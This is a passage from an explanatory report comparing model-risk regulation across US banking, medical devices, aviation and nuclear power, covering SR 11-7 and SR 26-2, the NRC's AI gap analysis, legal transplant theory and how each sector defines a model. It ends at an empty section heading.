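# Transferring regulatory concepts between finance, medicine, aviation and nuclear power, with lessons for general-purpose AI

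## Four sectors, four ways of regulating

Banks, medical device makers, aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators all rely on models, which turn input data into estimates or predictions for use in decisions. A bank estimates how many borrowers will default, an aircraft manufacturer predicts the load at which a wing will fail, and a nuclear operator calculates how hot the fuel will get if a cooling pipe breaks. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rely on a wrong or misused model. Since 2000, US bank supervisors have developed a vocabulary for controlling it. Regulators elsewhere control similar risks but use different terms, use the same terms in different senses, or have no matching concept. This mismatch matters more now that companies build general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of tasks and have no single intended use) into products for all of these sectors.

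### Institution, product, design, facility

Bank supervisors oversee institutions on an ongoing basis. In the United States, three federal agencies do this: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most of the remaining state banks. Examiners review each bank every 12 to 18 months, and work year-round at the largest ones. Outside the capital rules, a bank does not normally need permission to start using a model, but examiners can ask about it afterwards. They can also raise a new subject without waiting for a new rule or an application from the bank. By June 2026, for example, they had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry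 Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters.

The bank itself, and ultimately its board, is responsible for running the bank prudently. Examiners who find a weakness can lower the bank's rating or issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to correct. For what the Federal Deposit Insurance Act calls an "unsafe or unsound practice", the agencies can take much stronger measures, including cease-and-desist orders, civil penalties and, in the extreme case, ending the bank's deposit insurance (OCC and FDIC, Federal Register, 2026).

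The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a product for a declared use. A device manufacturer states what its device is for and which patients it is for, and the evidence the FDA requires depends on that statement. Most of the scrutiny comes before sale. The riskiest devices need full approval, many moderate-risk devices need only be shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and most low-risk devices go on sale without review. After that, the manufacturer must report serious injuries and malfunctions, and the FDA inspects its factories. The manufacturer remains responsible throughout. The FDA has little authority over hospitals, and doctors may lawfully use a device for a purpose the manufacturer never declared. If a manufacturer breaks the rules, the FDA can issue a warning letter, order a recall, withdraw approval, or go to court to seize the goods or stop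 their sale.

Aviation authorities certify a design and also approve the organisation responsible for it. To get a type certificate, which approves an aircraft design, the applicant must show that the design meets published airworthiness standards. In Europe, the company normally needs a design organisation approval as well. The authority examines its staff, procedures and internal checks, and then lets it settle some technical questions itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly lets employees of the manufacturer make certain findings on its behalf. Factories, airlines and repair shops hold approvals of their own. The certificate holder is responsible for the design, and the airline for keeping each aircraft airworthy. If a fault emerges, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or stop flying the aircraft, and it can suspend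 or revoke certificates. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes.

Nuclear regulators license a facility together with its safety analysis. Before a plant can run, its operator must analyse the accidents that the plant has to withstand and show, largely by computer calculation, that it would do so. After licensing, the operator has to keep the analysis current, judge proposed changes to the plant against it, and ask the regulator before making any change that goes beyond set limits. The operator, as licensee, is responsible even where a supplier did the calculations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a licensee, order a shutdown, or modify, suspend or revoke the licence. In Britain, breaching a licence condition is a criminal offence.

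Regulators in all four sectors review a model only where it affects something they regulate. A bank examiner may review any model the bank uses, including one used only in the back office. The FDA reviews a model when it is part of a product or contributes to the evidence supporting one. Aviation and nuclear regulators review models mostly when they are used to show that something else, such as a wing or a reactor core, is safe.

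### The bank supervisors' vocabulary

Four concepts from banking recur below. A model inventory is a record that an organisation maintains of the models it uses or is developing. A good one lists each model's purpose, the restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned checks.

Tiering means sorting models into classes so that riskier ones get more scrutiny. A bank might give a full review to a model that helps set its capital, and a brief one to a model that forecasts call-centre staffing.

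Effective challenge is critical analysis of a model by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get it changed. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw does not provide effective challenge if everyone is free to ignore the finding.

In independent validation, people who did not build the model and have no stake in the result check that it performs as expected for its use. They normally start before the bank first uses the model and repeat the checks for as long as the bank relies on it.

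### From model validation to model risk management

The vocabulary grew out of a change in how banks worked. In 1996 an amendment to the Basel Capital Accord, the international agreement on bank capital, allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) points out that the amendment does not use the term "model risk". Two years later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. One of its typical trades was to hold corporate bonds and bet against US Treasuries as a hedge, assuming a correlation of about 96% between the two. This gave the position an estimated monthly volatility of about 8.1%. At a correlation of 85% it would have been 19.2%, and the actual correlation had been as low as 75% only six years before. By the mid to late 1990s some banks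 had set up units to validate models independently of the people who built them.

The OCC made this practice a supervisory matter on 30 May 2000 with bulletin OCC 2000-16. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) reported several cases in which decision makers had relied on wrong estimates, or had read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their banks. In many more cases, banks had avoided large losses only by luck. The OCC sent the bulletin to examiners and the chief executives of all national banks. It described three ways to validate a model: independent review of its logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of its predictions with later events. It also called for a catalogue of models and for validators "as independent as possible" from the builders. The OCC allowed small banks some flexibility and left senior management to weigh costs and benefits.

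Validation alone did not stop financial institutions from underestimating their potential losses before the 2008 financial crisis. Large banks used models of "economic capital" to estimate the losses they had to be able to absorb, typically calibrated so that the bank's chance of default within a year was about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Of 16 financial institutions that had published such estimates, four then lost at least one and a half times the estimated amount within a year. The count comes from Oliver Wyman, the consultancy where Brown and colleagues worked, and the firms are not a random sample, since they all went through the same crisis. Still, four in 16 is far more than one in 2,000. Because banks used these models for internal assessments, supervisors had not subjected them to standardised formal review. Brown and colleagues also cite work arguing that the limits of the best-known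 credit models were more widely understood before the crisis than later accounts suggest. If so, the way banks used their models contributed as much to the failure as the mathematics did.

The Federal Reserve and OCC took roughly this view in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued on 4 April 2011 and usually known by the number of its covering letter, SR 11-7. The 21-page guidance covers the development, use, validation, governance and retirement of models. It replaced the 2000 bulletin, according to the OCC's announcement (reposted on a forum as *OCC's expectations for banks using quantitative models*). The Federal Reserve applied it "as appropriate" to all the banking organisations it supervised, whatever their size. The FDIC adopted it only in 2017, and did not expect it to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant,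 complex or risky.

Banks spent heavily on compliance. By 2015 a large bank commonly had 50 to 150 models for the Federal Reserve's annual stress test alone, each needing four to eight weeks of validation. Brown and colleagues saw model risk groups approaching the size of the groups that built the models. It is hard to tell how much of this the guidance caused, because the stress tests were mandatory and the Federal Reserve made model risk management a key part of its review of them.

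### Guidance and binding rules

SR 11-7 was guidance, meaning a regulator's published statement of good practice that is not legally binding. A binding rule normally goes through public notice and comment, enters the Code of Federal Regulations, and gives the regulator grounds to act as soon as someone breaks it. Some binding rules on bank models did exist in 2011. A footnote in the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), lists capital rules with explicit validation requirements for the banks subject to them. Bank models outside those rules were covered only by guidance.

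Guidance could nevertheless hurt a bank that ignored it. In its 2000 bulletin, the OCC wrote that managing a bank's risks with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice", which is close to the wording of the statute on cease-and-desist orders and penalties. A bank could not violate the bulletin itself, but disregarding it could supply evidence for a case under the statute. In 2011 the agencies used less pointed language, writing that all banks should make their policies consistent with "supervisory expectations".

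Many people in banking came to treat those expectations as requirements. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that the 2011 text was formally nonbinding but included no acknowledgment of this, which left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it. The firm writes in the same memo that the guidance "required" a review of every model at least once a year, although the agencies had written "should". In 2025 the OCC clarified to community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models annually.

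### SR 26-2 and what it left in force

On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps all four concepts but describes them in less detail. It leaves out generative and agentic AI. The OCC later issued a separate framework for examiners on those systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

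The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be "most relevant" to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. This threshold is not a legal cutoff, so a smaller bank may still fall within the guidance if its models are numerous and complex or if it does business outside traditional community banking. Sullivan & Cromwell trace the figure to the OCC's upper asset limit for community banks.

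The agencies said, more bluntly than regulators usually do, that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". But they added in a footnote that supervisory action may still follow for violations of law, or for unsafe or unsound practices that stem from insufficient management of model risk. Bad modelling could therefore still lead to an enforcement order, as the OCC had set out in 2000.

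It soon became narrower. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a binding rule, effective from 2 November, that defines an unsafe or unsound practice in regulation for the first time. Under the definition in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention if such harm "could reasonably be expected" or if the bank has broken a banking law. Anything less is a "supervisory observation", which the bank may decline to act on. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and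 FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The law firm adds that examiners may still consider observations when they rate a bank's management.

Under SR 26-2, the lack of a model inventory is not by itself grounds for criticizing a bank, and under the August rule an examiner who wants to compel the bank to correct it generally has to connect it to material financial harm. Opponents of the rule objected that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, and that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often act too late. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match supervisory experience. The objection has some force for models, at least, because a flawed model can appear to work for years while conditions are calm. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC themselves recommended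 continued validation in good times because estimates of risk can then become too optimistic.

The best-developed vocabulary for model risk now rests on guidance that its own issuers have declared unenforceable, backed by a statute that applies mainly when a bank's finances are in danger. That vocabulary also assumes that one institution is responsible for many models and that an examiner can return the next year to ask about any of them. An FDA reviewer assesses a product for a declared use and has no such continuing access to the hospital. An aviation authority or nuclear regulator can withhold a certificate or licence, but a bank examiner reviewing an ordinary credit model has none to withhold. These differences matter when a concept made for one of these arrangements is needed in another.

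## What it means for a regulator to lack a concept

A nuclear or aviation rulebook without the words "effective challenge" may still contain an equivalent rule, or it may not. A glossary would help only with a missing word, so it is worth finding out whether a regulator lacks the word or the rule before offering it a concept from another sector.

People tend to conflate four situations when they say a regulator lacks a concept. In the mildest, the regulator doesn't use the term but has a functional equivalent, a different rule or institution that does the same job. For example, the FDA sorts devices by risk and calls this "classification", which a bank examiner would recognise as tiering.

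A shared word with two meanings can do more damage than a missing word, because nobody notices the problem. Lawyers encounter this when they translate the French *juge de paix* as "justice of the peace". The *juge de paix*, an office France abolished in 1958, was a paid judge who mostly heard small civil disputes, while an English justice of the peace is an unpaid volunteer who mostly tries minor crimes. In the four sectors, the most harmful example is "validation", which bankers, device makers and engineers use for different checks.

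Sometimes a regulator does not draw a distinction, often because the rules date from a time when the two things always occurred together. When only people could read a gauge, "the plant must log the reading every shift" and "a technician must log the reading every shift" had the same effect, so drafters had no reason to choose between them.

A regulator may also understand a distinction but lack the power or staff to act on it. The FDA is in this position when a doctor uses a device for a purpose its manufacturer never declared. So is a US bank examiner who finds that a bank has no model inventory but cannot link this to financial harm.

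### Telling the four apart

When legal systems use different vocabulary, the standard method in comparative law is to start from the problem that a rule solves and look for whatever solves it in the other system. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz set out this method in their textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Law*. Two invented cases show how to use it as a test. Suppose that companies A and B rely on the same flawed model, and a reviewer at each company finds the flaw. Company A stops using the model because of the reviewer's objection, while managers at company B file the objection and keep using the model. The companies differ only in whether the reviewer has influence, which effective challenge requires.

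1. Would the regulator treat A and B differently, for instance by refusing B's application? If so, it has the concept in working order, and at most it lacks the name.
2. If it would treat them alike, do its staff notice the difference anyway, in inspection notes or in public complaints? If they do, the regulator probably lacks power or staff. Asking what a new statute or ten more specialists would change helps to show which.
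3. If nobody there notices the difference, the regulator does not draw the distinction.

When regulators use the same word, it is also necessary to check which of the companies each regulator would apply it to. A regulator that says both A and B have "independent review" is using the phrase in a sense that does not cover influence. It might still care about influence under another name, so this check cannot replace the three questions.

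The test works best on a regulator's actual decisions, because its published documents can mislead. Inspectors may never check a written requirement, and reviewers may insist on something no document mentions.

### The NRC's search for gaps in its own rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done roughly this kind of search for AI. In June 2023 it began to assess whether its rules were adequate for AI in the activities it regulates. The Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit contractor, did the analysis and reported in October 2024. The analysis covered the regulations and, according to the NRC, more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe methods that the agency's staff accept for meeting the regulations. The institute began with the guides because they are often more detailed, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. For each guide, it asked whether anyone could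 use AI within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that use, and whether it gave reviewers adequate help in evaluating that use.

The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories. The largest category concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. This category and a related one on "implied manual actions" consist of guides written on the assumption that a person does the work. Their drafters had not distinguished between getting a task done and having a human do it.

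The category on control rooms shows more clearly how a regulator can fail to draw a distinction. Some guides describe how to keep a control room habitable during an accident, with clean air, enough oxygen and low radiation. The same measures generally also protect critical equipment. If a plant ran itself, there might be nobody in the control room, but the equipment would still need protection. The guides would then have to separate two purposes that one set of measures had always served.

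In other cases the NRC already had a functional equivalent. The institute judged the guides on software for safety-related uses adequate for AI as well as other software, though they might need a supplement.

The guides on "special computations" had a more serious problem, because they generally gave reviewers too little guidance on calculations that relied on AI. A conventional safety calculation can go wrong because its equations or inputs are wrong, but a machine-learning model can also go wrong because the plant is in a state unlike any in its training data. The institute wanted systems to detect inputs unlike the training data, flag anomalous outputs and keep errors from spreading. As a standard first check, developers already hold back some of the data and see whether the model's error on it is similar to its error on the training data. The institute thought that reviewers needed more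 than this check, and that AI practitioners should advise on what to add.

The remaining categories cover testing before a plant starts up, operator training, and radiation safety. The radiation safety guides imply, in line with NRC requirements, that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. These rules already separate people from software, even if nobody wrote them with language models in mind.

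The regulations themselves held up better. Most require an action without specifying who or what must complete it, and most leave the method of calculation open. NEI Magazine reports exceptions for models of the emergency core cooling system and of fracture toughness (how well reactor steel resists cracking), where the regulations call for physics-based models with particular attributes. They would therefore favour a physics-based cooling calculation over an equally accurate neural network. In effect, the NRC has restricted machine learning in these areas for decades without having a rule on AI.

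The NRC now describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), a submission to an international safety review, adds that guidance may need work in certain areas. Both statements are fair answers to the institute's questions, which were about how the text of a guide fits a technology. Checking that fit can reveal a rule that would block AI or a place where a reviewer would have no criteria, but not whether the NRC and the FDA use a word in different senses or whether the NRC has enough people who could judge an AI system. The institute also wasn't looking for concepts from other sectors, so its count of 71 doesn't establish whether the NRC has an equivalent of effective challenge.

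The agency addressed staffing separately, completing an "AI Competency Model" in August 2024 that it uses to identify the skills its staff lack. Matt Dennis, the data scientist who leads its work on the AI strategic plan, said in February 2025 that the regulations were flexible enough, but that verifying whether an AI system was explainable and interpretable enough to meet them was "a little more nuanced" (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). A flexible rule lets an applicant propose an AI system but doesn't specify how the applicant should prove that the system is safe.

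The institute made six recommendations. It called for guidance on data quality, on testing for rare events, on fail-safe design, and on the testing and documentation of computations. It also suggested a pilot programme and a look at the work of other federal agencies. An NRC working group then discussed nine ways to proceed, which Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, sorted into two groups:

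| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| Report in the NRC's NUREG series | Revise existing guides one by one |
| Research information letter | Rely on consensus standards for AI |
| Interim staff guidance | Change nothing |
| Desk guide for staff | Make a new regulation |
| One regulatory guide for all uses of AI | |

The working group recommended that each subject area choose the document that suited it, since a desk guide might help inspectors but be useless to someone developing a cybersecurity plan.

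All the preferred options are forms of guidance, so the NRC would introduce new concepts much as US bank supervisors did in 2011, though it could back them with its power to withhold approval. The group had reason to be reluctant to rely on consensus standards, because the institute had found it difficult to derive practical guidance from the existing ones. Delay is also a problem. Dennis noted that without guidance, both the applicant and the evaluator have difficulty judging whether an application is complete.

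### Borrowing from another regulator

A regulator that lacks a concept can take it from one that already has it, and the NRC has considered doing so. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* said that future efforts might draw on the FDA or the Federal Aviation Administration. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States had just published joint principles for AI, and *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness* (Dennis, 2025) noted that medical device regulators in the same three countries had taken a similar approach.

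Legal scholars call a rule or concept that moves from one legal system or field into another a legal transplant, and they have argued for 50 years about whether such borrowing works. Otto Kahn-Freund and Alan Watson introduced the metaphor almost simultaneously in 1974, according to the German study *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und Transformation*. The idea quickly became central to comparative law, as Graziadei describes in a handbook survey of the debate. Most of the debate is about countries, so applying it to sectors within one country requires some adjustments.

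In *Legal Transplants* (1974), the legal historian Watson argued that law grows mainly by copying. His best evidence was Roman law. Much of continental Europe adopted rules that the emperor Justinian had compiled in sixth-century Constantinople for a society very different from their own. This could hardly have happened on such a scale if rules had to fit their societies closely. Watson's explanation was that lawyers use rules that are readily available and carry authority.

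A rule's presence in the statute book does not show that it works as it did in the legal system it came from, and Watson did not claim that it does. In later work he replied that he had long held that a transplanted rule differs from the original, and that people borrow whatever they can write down, such as rules, concepts and structures. This reply defends his historical account but makes it less useful for policy. On his account, terms should spread easily, as they did when British officials adopted bank definitions for government models, but their spread does not show whether they reduce any risk.

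In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), the labour lawyer Kahn-Freund placed legal institutions on a scale from those that transfer as easily as a carburettor between cars to those that, like a transplanted kidney, may be rejected. In the eighteenth century Montesquieu had thought that differences in climate, custom and religion would usually prevent a nation's laws from suiting another. Kahn-Freund believed that these obstacles had lost much of their force while political ones had grown. In his view, family law moved fairly easily, but rules that distribute power among the state, the courts and organised groups did not. Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 borrowed heavily from American labour law. Most trade unions refused to register under it, and Parliament repealed it in 1974.

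Watson answered in 1976 that reformers had often borrowed successfully while knowing nothing about the politics behind a foreign rule. That may well be true of his examples, but they come mostly from private law, such as contract and property, where fewer organised groups stand to lose. Kahn-Freund also expected rules of this kind to transfer more easily. For regulators, Kahn-Freund's argument seems the most useful in the debate. Almost any organisation could start keeping a model inventory, because it is a record. But effective challenge requires someone who can force the people who built a model to change it, so it depends on who has power inside the organisation and whether a regulator will back them.

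Pierre Legrand took the most extreme position, in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997). He argued that a rule consists of its words and the meaning that a community of lawyers gives them, based on its own history and habits of thought. On this view, only the words can cross a border. Lawyers on the other side give them their own meaning, which makes a different rule, so all that has moved is "a meaningless form of words".

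Taken strictly, Legrand's argument implies that no rule could pass even between two judges on the same court, since they too have different histories. Watson thought that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses. A defender of Legrand can reply that the problem is one of degree, and that a rule keeps more of its meaning when it moves between similar communities. Sectors within one country share courts, a language and a legal profession, so a rule should lose less meaning between the FDA and the NRC than between France and England. But doctors, engineers and bankers form separate communities, and the history of the word "validation" suggests that Legrand was partly right.

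In *Legal Irritants* (1998), Gunther Teubner instead described a foreign rule as an irritant. He argued that it disturbs the ties between law and other parts of society, including the way firms do business. The rule takes on a new meaning, its surroundings change in response, and nobody can plan the outcome. His example was "good faith", a central idea in German contract law, which a 1993 European directive on unfair consumer contracts had brought into British law. He expected it to develop differently in Britain, partly because British firms deal with each other more at arm's length.

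When the House of Lords first applied the new test, in 2001, it read good faith as fair and open dealing, which seemed to have little wider effect. But in 2013 an English judge found an implied duty of good faith in an ordinary distribution agreement between two companies, well outside consumer law, and mentioned European legislation as one route by which the idea had entered English law. Teubner had predicted something of this sort, but he had not said when or where, and the judge had other reasons as well. A sceptic can object that a theory like this fits almost any outcome. Still, the case suggests that a regulator which borrows a concept should monitor the neighbouring rules as well as the new one.

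### New words, old practice

A transplanted concept can also fail without outsiders noticing. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). An organisation needs outsiders to see it as legitimate, so it gains trust and money by adopting the offices and procedures they expect, whether or not these help with its work. When they would interfere with the work, the organisation keeps them separate from it and avoids close inspection that would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. A bank would be decoupling if it set up a validation unit, showed it to examiners and kept using every model the unit rejected.

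Decoupling between policy and practice is not always permanent. Tim Hallett, in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), studied an urban elementary school where teachers had long worked around the official accountability policy, until a new principal began to enforce it. Practice moved towards the policy, amid a good deal of turmoil. This fits Meyer and Rowan's explanation quite well, since practice changed after somebody started to check. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), described another form of decoupling that checking compliance does not fix, in which an organisation carries out a policy in full but the policy does little for its purpose. For example, a bank could keep a perfect inventory of its models and still misuse them.

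The NRC recently adopted a new word in a way that resembles decoupling but falls short of it. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order gives the new term the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and federal law covers the same technologies as before unless Congress changes it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

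On 29 October, the NRC wrote on its web page *Artificial Intelligence* that it was "harnessing the power of Artificial Intelligence" and looked ahead to "AI-enabled plant monitoring systems". By 4 November, it had changed these terms to "super intelligence" and "SI-enabled", leaving the mission statement otherwise unchanged. The AI Strategic Plan and the AI and Data Steering Committee kept their names. Both versions of the page carry a notice that the old and new terms refer to the same technologies. Elsewhere on its website, the NRC now writes that the assessment it began in June 2023 was about "SI technologies".

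The change of term makes no difference under the paired-case test. A plant operator that called its pump-monitoring software AI in September and SI in November would face the same regulatory guides, with the same gaps. This is not quite decoupling, in which practice lags behind a promised change, because the NRC promised no such change. The order required only a new word, and the NRC supplied one, stating that it meant the same technologies as before.

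The government's new word still causes some trouble because it already had another meaning. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that AI developers typically use it to refer to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. An AI researcher who reads about "SI-enabled plant monitoring" may picture such an intellect rather than software that monitors pumps.

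The order has also left organisations with two vocabularies to manage, as Dickey warned the day after it was issued (*AI by any other name?*, 2026). Federal documents may refer to SI while statutes, state laws and contracts still refer to AI. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Federal usage is uneven too. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names.

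The concept may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the definition of AI. If Congress enacted a definition of AI that covered different systems, federal laws that rely on it could begin to distinguish between two pieces of plant software that they now treat alike.

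## Model, model risk and context of use

The four concepts from banking apply only to what a bank counts as a model. A tool that falls outside the definition normally stays out of the inventory, and the bank has no reason under the guidance to validate it. The definition of a model matters less in the other sectors, where regulators start from a product, a design or a plant.

### What counts as a model

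SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into numerical estimates by applying "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions". It divided a model into three components, which deliver data and assumptions, turn them into estimates, and translate the estimates into useful business information. Because the third component was part of the model, a bank that calculated a loss correctly but reported it misleadingly still had a fault in its model.

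The Federal Reserve and the other agencies narrowed the definition of a model when they replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. A model now has to be a "complex" method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The new definition drops "mathematical" theories, techniques, assumptions and the three components. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. They give no test for how complex a method must be.

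Medical device engineers use the term "computational model". In November 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a technical standard for judging such models, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually known as V&V 40. Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with a physical test. An early set of slides from the committee behind the standard, ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, listed several roles for a model. A model can supply evidence about a device, run inside one, or be the device itself, as when software helps a doctor make a clinical decision. One of the committee's examples was a "logical algorithm in a control system", which might cover a simple alert. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational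 modelling in device submissions is narrower. MDIC (2024), a consortium of device makers and regulators, describes the guidance as closely related to V&V 40 and applicable to physics-based or mechanistic models, such as a simulation of blood moving through a pump.

In nuclear regulation the equivalent term is "evaluation model". The NRC's rule on emergency core cooling defines it as the whole framework for calculating how a reactor behaves when it loses coolant. This includes the computer programs, their assumptions and parameter values, the procedures for preparing inputs and handling outputs, and any analysis that engineers do outside the programs. Two operators that run the same program with different input procedures therefore have different evaluation models.

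Aviation authorities mostly do not ask whether something is a model. Manufacturers normally develop onboard software to the DO-178C standard, whether the software applies a statistical theory or a single rule. A calculation that engineers make on the ground, such as the load on a wing, is a method of analysis. The FAA accepts structural analysis without further tests only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. In a supplement to DO-178C, "model" means a formal representation of the software's requirements or design. Engineers can generate code from it, but it does not produce estimates. For neural networks, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has introduced the "AI/ML constituent", a group of hardware or software items that contains at least one machine-learning model.

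Three simple tools show how far these boundaries differ: a spreadsheet that multiplies figures by fixed factors and adds them up, an alert that goes off when a reading passes a fixed limit, and a neural network trained on past cases to predict a number.

| Definition | Spreadsheet | Fixed-limit alert | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Yes, if the total is an estimate | Unclear | Yes |
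| SR 26-2 (2026) | No | No, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind it | Yes, unless generative or agentic |
| FDA device guidance (2023) | Only if it calculates a physical process | No | No, if it only learns from data |
| Nuclear evaluation model | Yes, if it is part of the accident calculation | No, though its limit may be an input | Possible, but the cooling rules favour physics |
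| Aviation | A method of analysis, if used to show compliance | Airborne software, if on the aircraft | AI/ML constituent, if on the aircraft |

The alert is "unclear" under SR 11-7 because a 2021 statement by the agencies on systems for detecting money laundering largely left banks to decide which of those systems were models. SR 26-2 also replaced that statement. A bank now clearly has no model if it copies a reporting threshold from a statute, but it may still have one if it sets the threshold from a statistical study of past fraud, even though either alert runs on a single line of code.

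The spreadsheet exclusion also depends on the calculation, not the software. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives whose risk it was measuring with a new statistical model that ran partly on spreadsheets. The bank's own inquiry found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. The whole method was more than simple arithmetic, so it would remain a model under SR 26-2. But the error itself was in simple arithmetic, and a bank that moved such a step into a separate file could argue that the file was exempt. A nuclear operator could not argue this, because an evaluation model includes the steps between programs.

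### Two meanings of model risk

SR 11-7 uses "model risk" in the broad sense, to cover both wrong and misused models. For instance, a bank might misuse a sound model built on prime mortgages by applying it to subprime borrowers. The consequences could include financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation.

SR 26-2 still covers misuse, stating that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. But it defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, a limit that the 2011 definition did not have. Suppose a credit model wrongly turns down reliable borrowers in one district. The borrowers bear most of the harm, and the bank loses a little interest. On the natural reading of the new definition, this is model risk only so far as it costs somebody money, for example when the bank has to pay a fine under fair-lending law.

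The Federal Reserve and the other agencies judge the size of a model's risk by combining its "inherent risk" with its exposure and purpose. Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, complexity and data. Exposure is how significant the output is to the bank's decisions, and tends to rise with the size of the portfolio. Purpose covers why the bank needs the model, and the agencies attach more risk to a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement.

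The FDA builds model risk from different parts. In the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft on AI in drug development, it has two factors:

- Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes to answering a question, compared with the other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.

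The FDA adds that model risk is "not risk intrinsic to the model". Suppose a drug company could answer a question with either a two-variable regression or an opaque neural network, and would rely on either to the same extent. The FDA would assign both the same model risk. A bank would assign the network a higher risk, because inherent risk rises with complexity. The FDA deals with the network's opacity later, when it considers what evidence would make the answer trustworthy.

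The bank supervisors' "exposure" also combines two things that the FDA separates: how much a decision relies on the model and how much is at stake. Separating them shows a company what it can change. It can seldom make a decision less dangerous, but it can often rely less on the model by adding a laboratory test.

### Context of use

To rate a model's influence, one has to know what the model is for. The FDA therefore has companies first state a "question of interest", the question or decision that the model will help with, and then a "context of use", the model's role and scope in answering it. The context of use sets out what the company will model, how it will use the output and whether it will also use other evidence to answer the question.

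Context of use is narrower than "intended use", the purpose a manufacturer declares for a product. A heart pump's intended use might be to support a patient's circulation for several weeks. The context of use for a simulation of that pump might be to predict damage to blood cells at two pump speeds that nobody has tested in the laboratory. One pump may have a single intended use but a dozen simulations, each with its own context of use.

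SR 26-2 has a looser counterpart to the FDA's context of use. The agencies recommend beginning development with a clear statement of purpose, and considering further analysis before extending a model to a new use. But a bank can give a model one broad purpose and then use it for many decisions. The agencies treat misuse as a source of model risk, whereas under the FDA's scheme a company that takes a model beyond its stated context of use has a new context and needs a new assessment. The FDA's scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because the developer has no single use to state.

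NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) divides the idea more finely. It separately defines intended use (what developers expect), permissible use (what is formally allowed), proposed use (what somebody now wants), accepted use (what has passed an assessment) and actual use (what takes place). These terms let a reviewer describe misuse precisely, as an actual use that was never an accepted use.

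### From NASA to the FDA

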